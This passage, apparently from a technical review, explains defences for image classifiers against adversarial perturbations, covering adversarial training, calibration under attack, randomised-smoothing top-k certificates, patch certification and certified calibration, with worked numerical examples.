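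The check roughly quadrupled the computing time on VGG16 and doubled it on ViT-B/16. Capelli and colleagues argue that methods of this kind are more robust by design, but they didn't test an attacker who knew about the check. Earlier attacks had already matched the internal features of real images from another class, so the results from Capelli and colleagues support this claim only for attackers who don't know about the check.

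### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each training step, it finds an alteration within the budget that raises the loss, then teaches the network to give the altered image its true label:

minimise the average of max{ L(x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The inner maximum is usually a PGD or FGSM attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights.

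*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in their wrong predictions, even on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their reported expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.19, compared with 0.67 for the normally trained networks. An overconfident network that is right 90% of the time can have an ECE of at most 0.10, so the 0.67 can't be a standard ECE if the normally trained networks were accurate and overconfident. The paper's plots of average confidence are better evidence of the difference between the two groups.

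The adversarially trained networks' lower confidence didn't make MSP better at finding errors on untouched images, where it ranked right and wrong predictions about equally well for both groups. Under PGD, confidence remained a useful warning for the adversarially trained networks but not for the ordinary ones. Under Square Attack, which few of the networks would have been trained on, the two groups were again similar. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits to the attacks used during training. However, the ordinary networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained ones under Square Attack, so the attack may also have been too weak to be a good test.

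Yan and Weng's measurements help explain why ordinary errors are no easier to find. In a ResNet18, light adversarial training raised the median robust radius from 0.23/255 to 0.85/255 for correct predictions and from 0.04/255 to 0.13/255 for wrong ones. Both groups moved away from the boundary, and the AUROC of the radius stayed at about 0.83. But the result depends on the network: the same training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955 for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

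Grabinski and colleagues briefly describe confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains the network to give all classes equal probability on attacked images and the true class full probability on untouched ones. With ten classes, the target for p1 on an attacked image is 0.1. The system can then reject attacked images with an ordinary threshold on MSP, without recovering their true labels.

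An attacker who wants a wrong label accepted must now find an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so a fair test should maximise the confidence of the wrong class. The training doesn't rule out such images. It may also make underconfidence attacks easier, because the network has learned to lower its confidence in response to small changes.

### What different guarantees cover

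Of the methods so far, only the no-flip certificate gives a guarantee. The table compares it with three kinds of guarantee that hold against attackers.

| Method | What it guarantees | Against which changes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-flip certificate | A limit on how often certified labels change | Six mild alterations, no attacks | One run per image after calibration |
| Certified top-k prediction | A class stays among the top k | Any change up to a stated L2 size | About 100,000 runs per image and some accuracy |
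| Patch certificate | The true class stays among the top k | Any change inside one region of a stated size | One run for every partial view of the image |
| Certified calibration | A limit on calibration error over a labelled test set | Small changes to every image | Repeated runs per image and a labelled test set |

### Certified top-k predictions

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier's output with a vote over many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. It ranks the classes by their share of the votes. A small change to the image can shift these shares only slightly, because the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily.

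Let q be a class's vote share and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. After any change with an L2 size of R, the new share lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ).

With σ = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.90 must stay between 0.78 and 0.96 after a change of size 0.25. The top class is certain to stay first as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the highest possible share of the second-ranked class.

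Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended this result to longer lists. To push a class out of the top k, an attacker must raise k rivals to its level at the same time. Take the t weakest of the k strongest rivals, and let s be their combined share. They can't all catch up if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ) / t.

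The left side is the class's lowest possible share, and the right side is the highest average share that the t rivals can reach. The guarantee holds if the inequality is true for any t from 1 to k.

Suppose four classes have vote shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and σ is 0.5. The first class is guaranteed to stay in first place only for changes smaller than 0.07, but to stay in the top three for changes smaller than 0.26. The second limit is larger because an attacker would have to raise all three other classes above the first, including the one with a share of 0.1.

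Jia and colleagues guaranteed that the true class would stay first under any change smaller than 0.5 for 46.6% of ImageNet images. The figure rose to 57.8% for staying in the top three and 62.8% for the top five. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.2% for the top class and 67.2% for the top three. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate the shares, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee per image. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

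A change with an L2 size of 0.5 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, it shifts each one by a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The common L∞ budget allows a shift of eight steps in every value, which gives an L2 size of 12.2. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most of the attacks in the detection literature.

The guarantee also applies to vote shares rather than softmax probabilities. A class that is certain to stay in the top five may still change rank, and its softmax probability on the original image could change completely. An operator who wants a protected measure of confidence could use the vote share.

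### Changes confined to a patch

A sticker on an object can change some pixels completely and leave the rest untouched, so the L2 size of the change may be far larger than smoothing can cover. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against such patches that uses a different kind of vote. It classifies many partial views of the image, each showing only a small area, and counts each result as a vote. A patch can affect only the votes from views it overlaps.

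In one example, 17 views give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "cat" and 4 to "dog". A patch overlaps three of the panda views, which leaves "panda" with 6 safe votes and lets the attacker reassign the other 3. Older methods compare two classes at a time. Because "cat" and "dog" could each reach 7 votes, these methods guarantee only that "panda" stays in the top three.

But raising both rivals to 6 would take two votes each, or four in total, and the attacker has only three, so at least one rival must stay behind "panda". The new method compares the minimum number of votes needed with the number the attacker has, so it can guarantee "panda" a place in the top two. It repeats this check for every possible patch position and certifies the image only if every position passes.

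Zhou and colleagues report a certified accuracy of up to 57.3% against a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, which covers nearly a fifth of a 224 by 224 image. The earlier method PatchGuard could not certify anything at that size. The guarantee involves no random sampling, but it does not hold if the attacker uses a larger patch or changes pixels across the whole image. Like smoothing, it protects a class's place in the list but does not cover softmax confidence.

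### Limits on calibration under attack

Certified calibration, an approach from 2024, addresses attacks that keep the label but change the confidence. It uses guaranteed limits on each image's confidence, such as those for vote shares, to calculate the worst calibration an attacker could cause within them. The squared error, the average of (r − c)² defined earlier, is highest when every right prediction gets its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one gets its highest.

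Suppose a smoothed classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 images and gives every prediction a vote share of 0.90. The squared error is 0.170 without an attack. With σ = 0.5, changes of size 0.25 can't change any label and can only move each share to between 0.78 and 0.96. An attack can therefore raise the squared error to at most 0.223.

The worst-case ECE is harder to find because images can move between bins and errors within a bin can cancel, so the 2024 method only approximates it. Both limits describe averages over a labelled test set, so an attacker could still make the confidence of a single prediction misleading without exceeding them. The limits also don't apply if the system reports ordinary softmax probabilities instead of the smoothed confidence.
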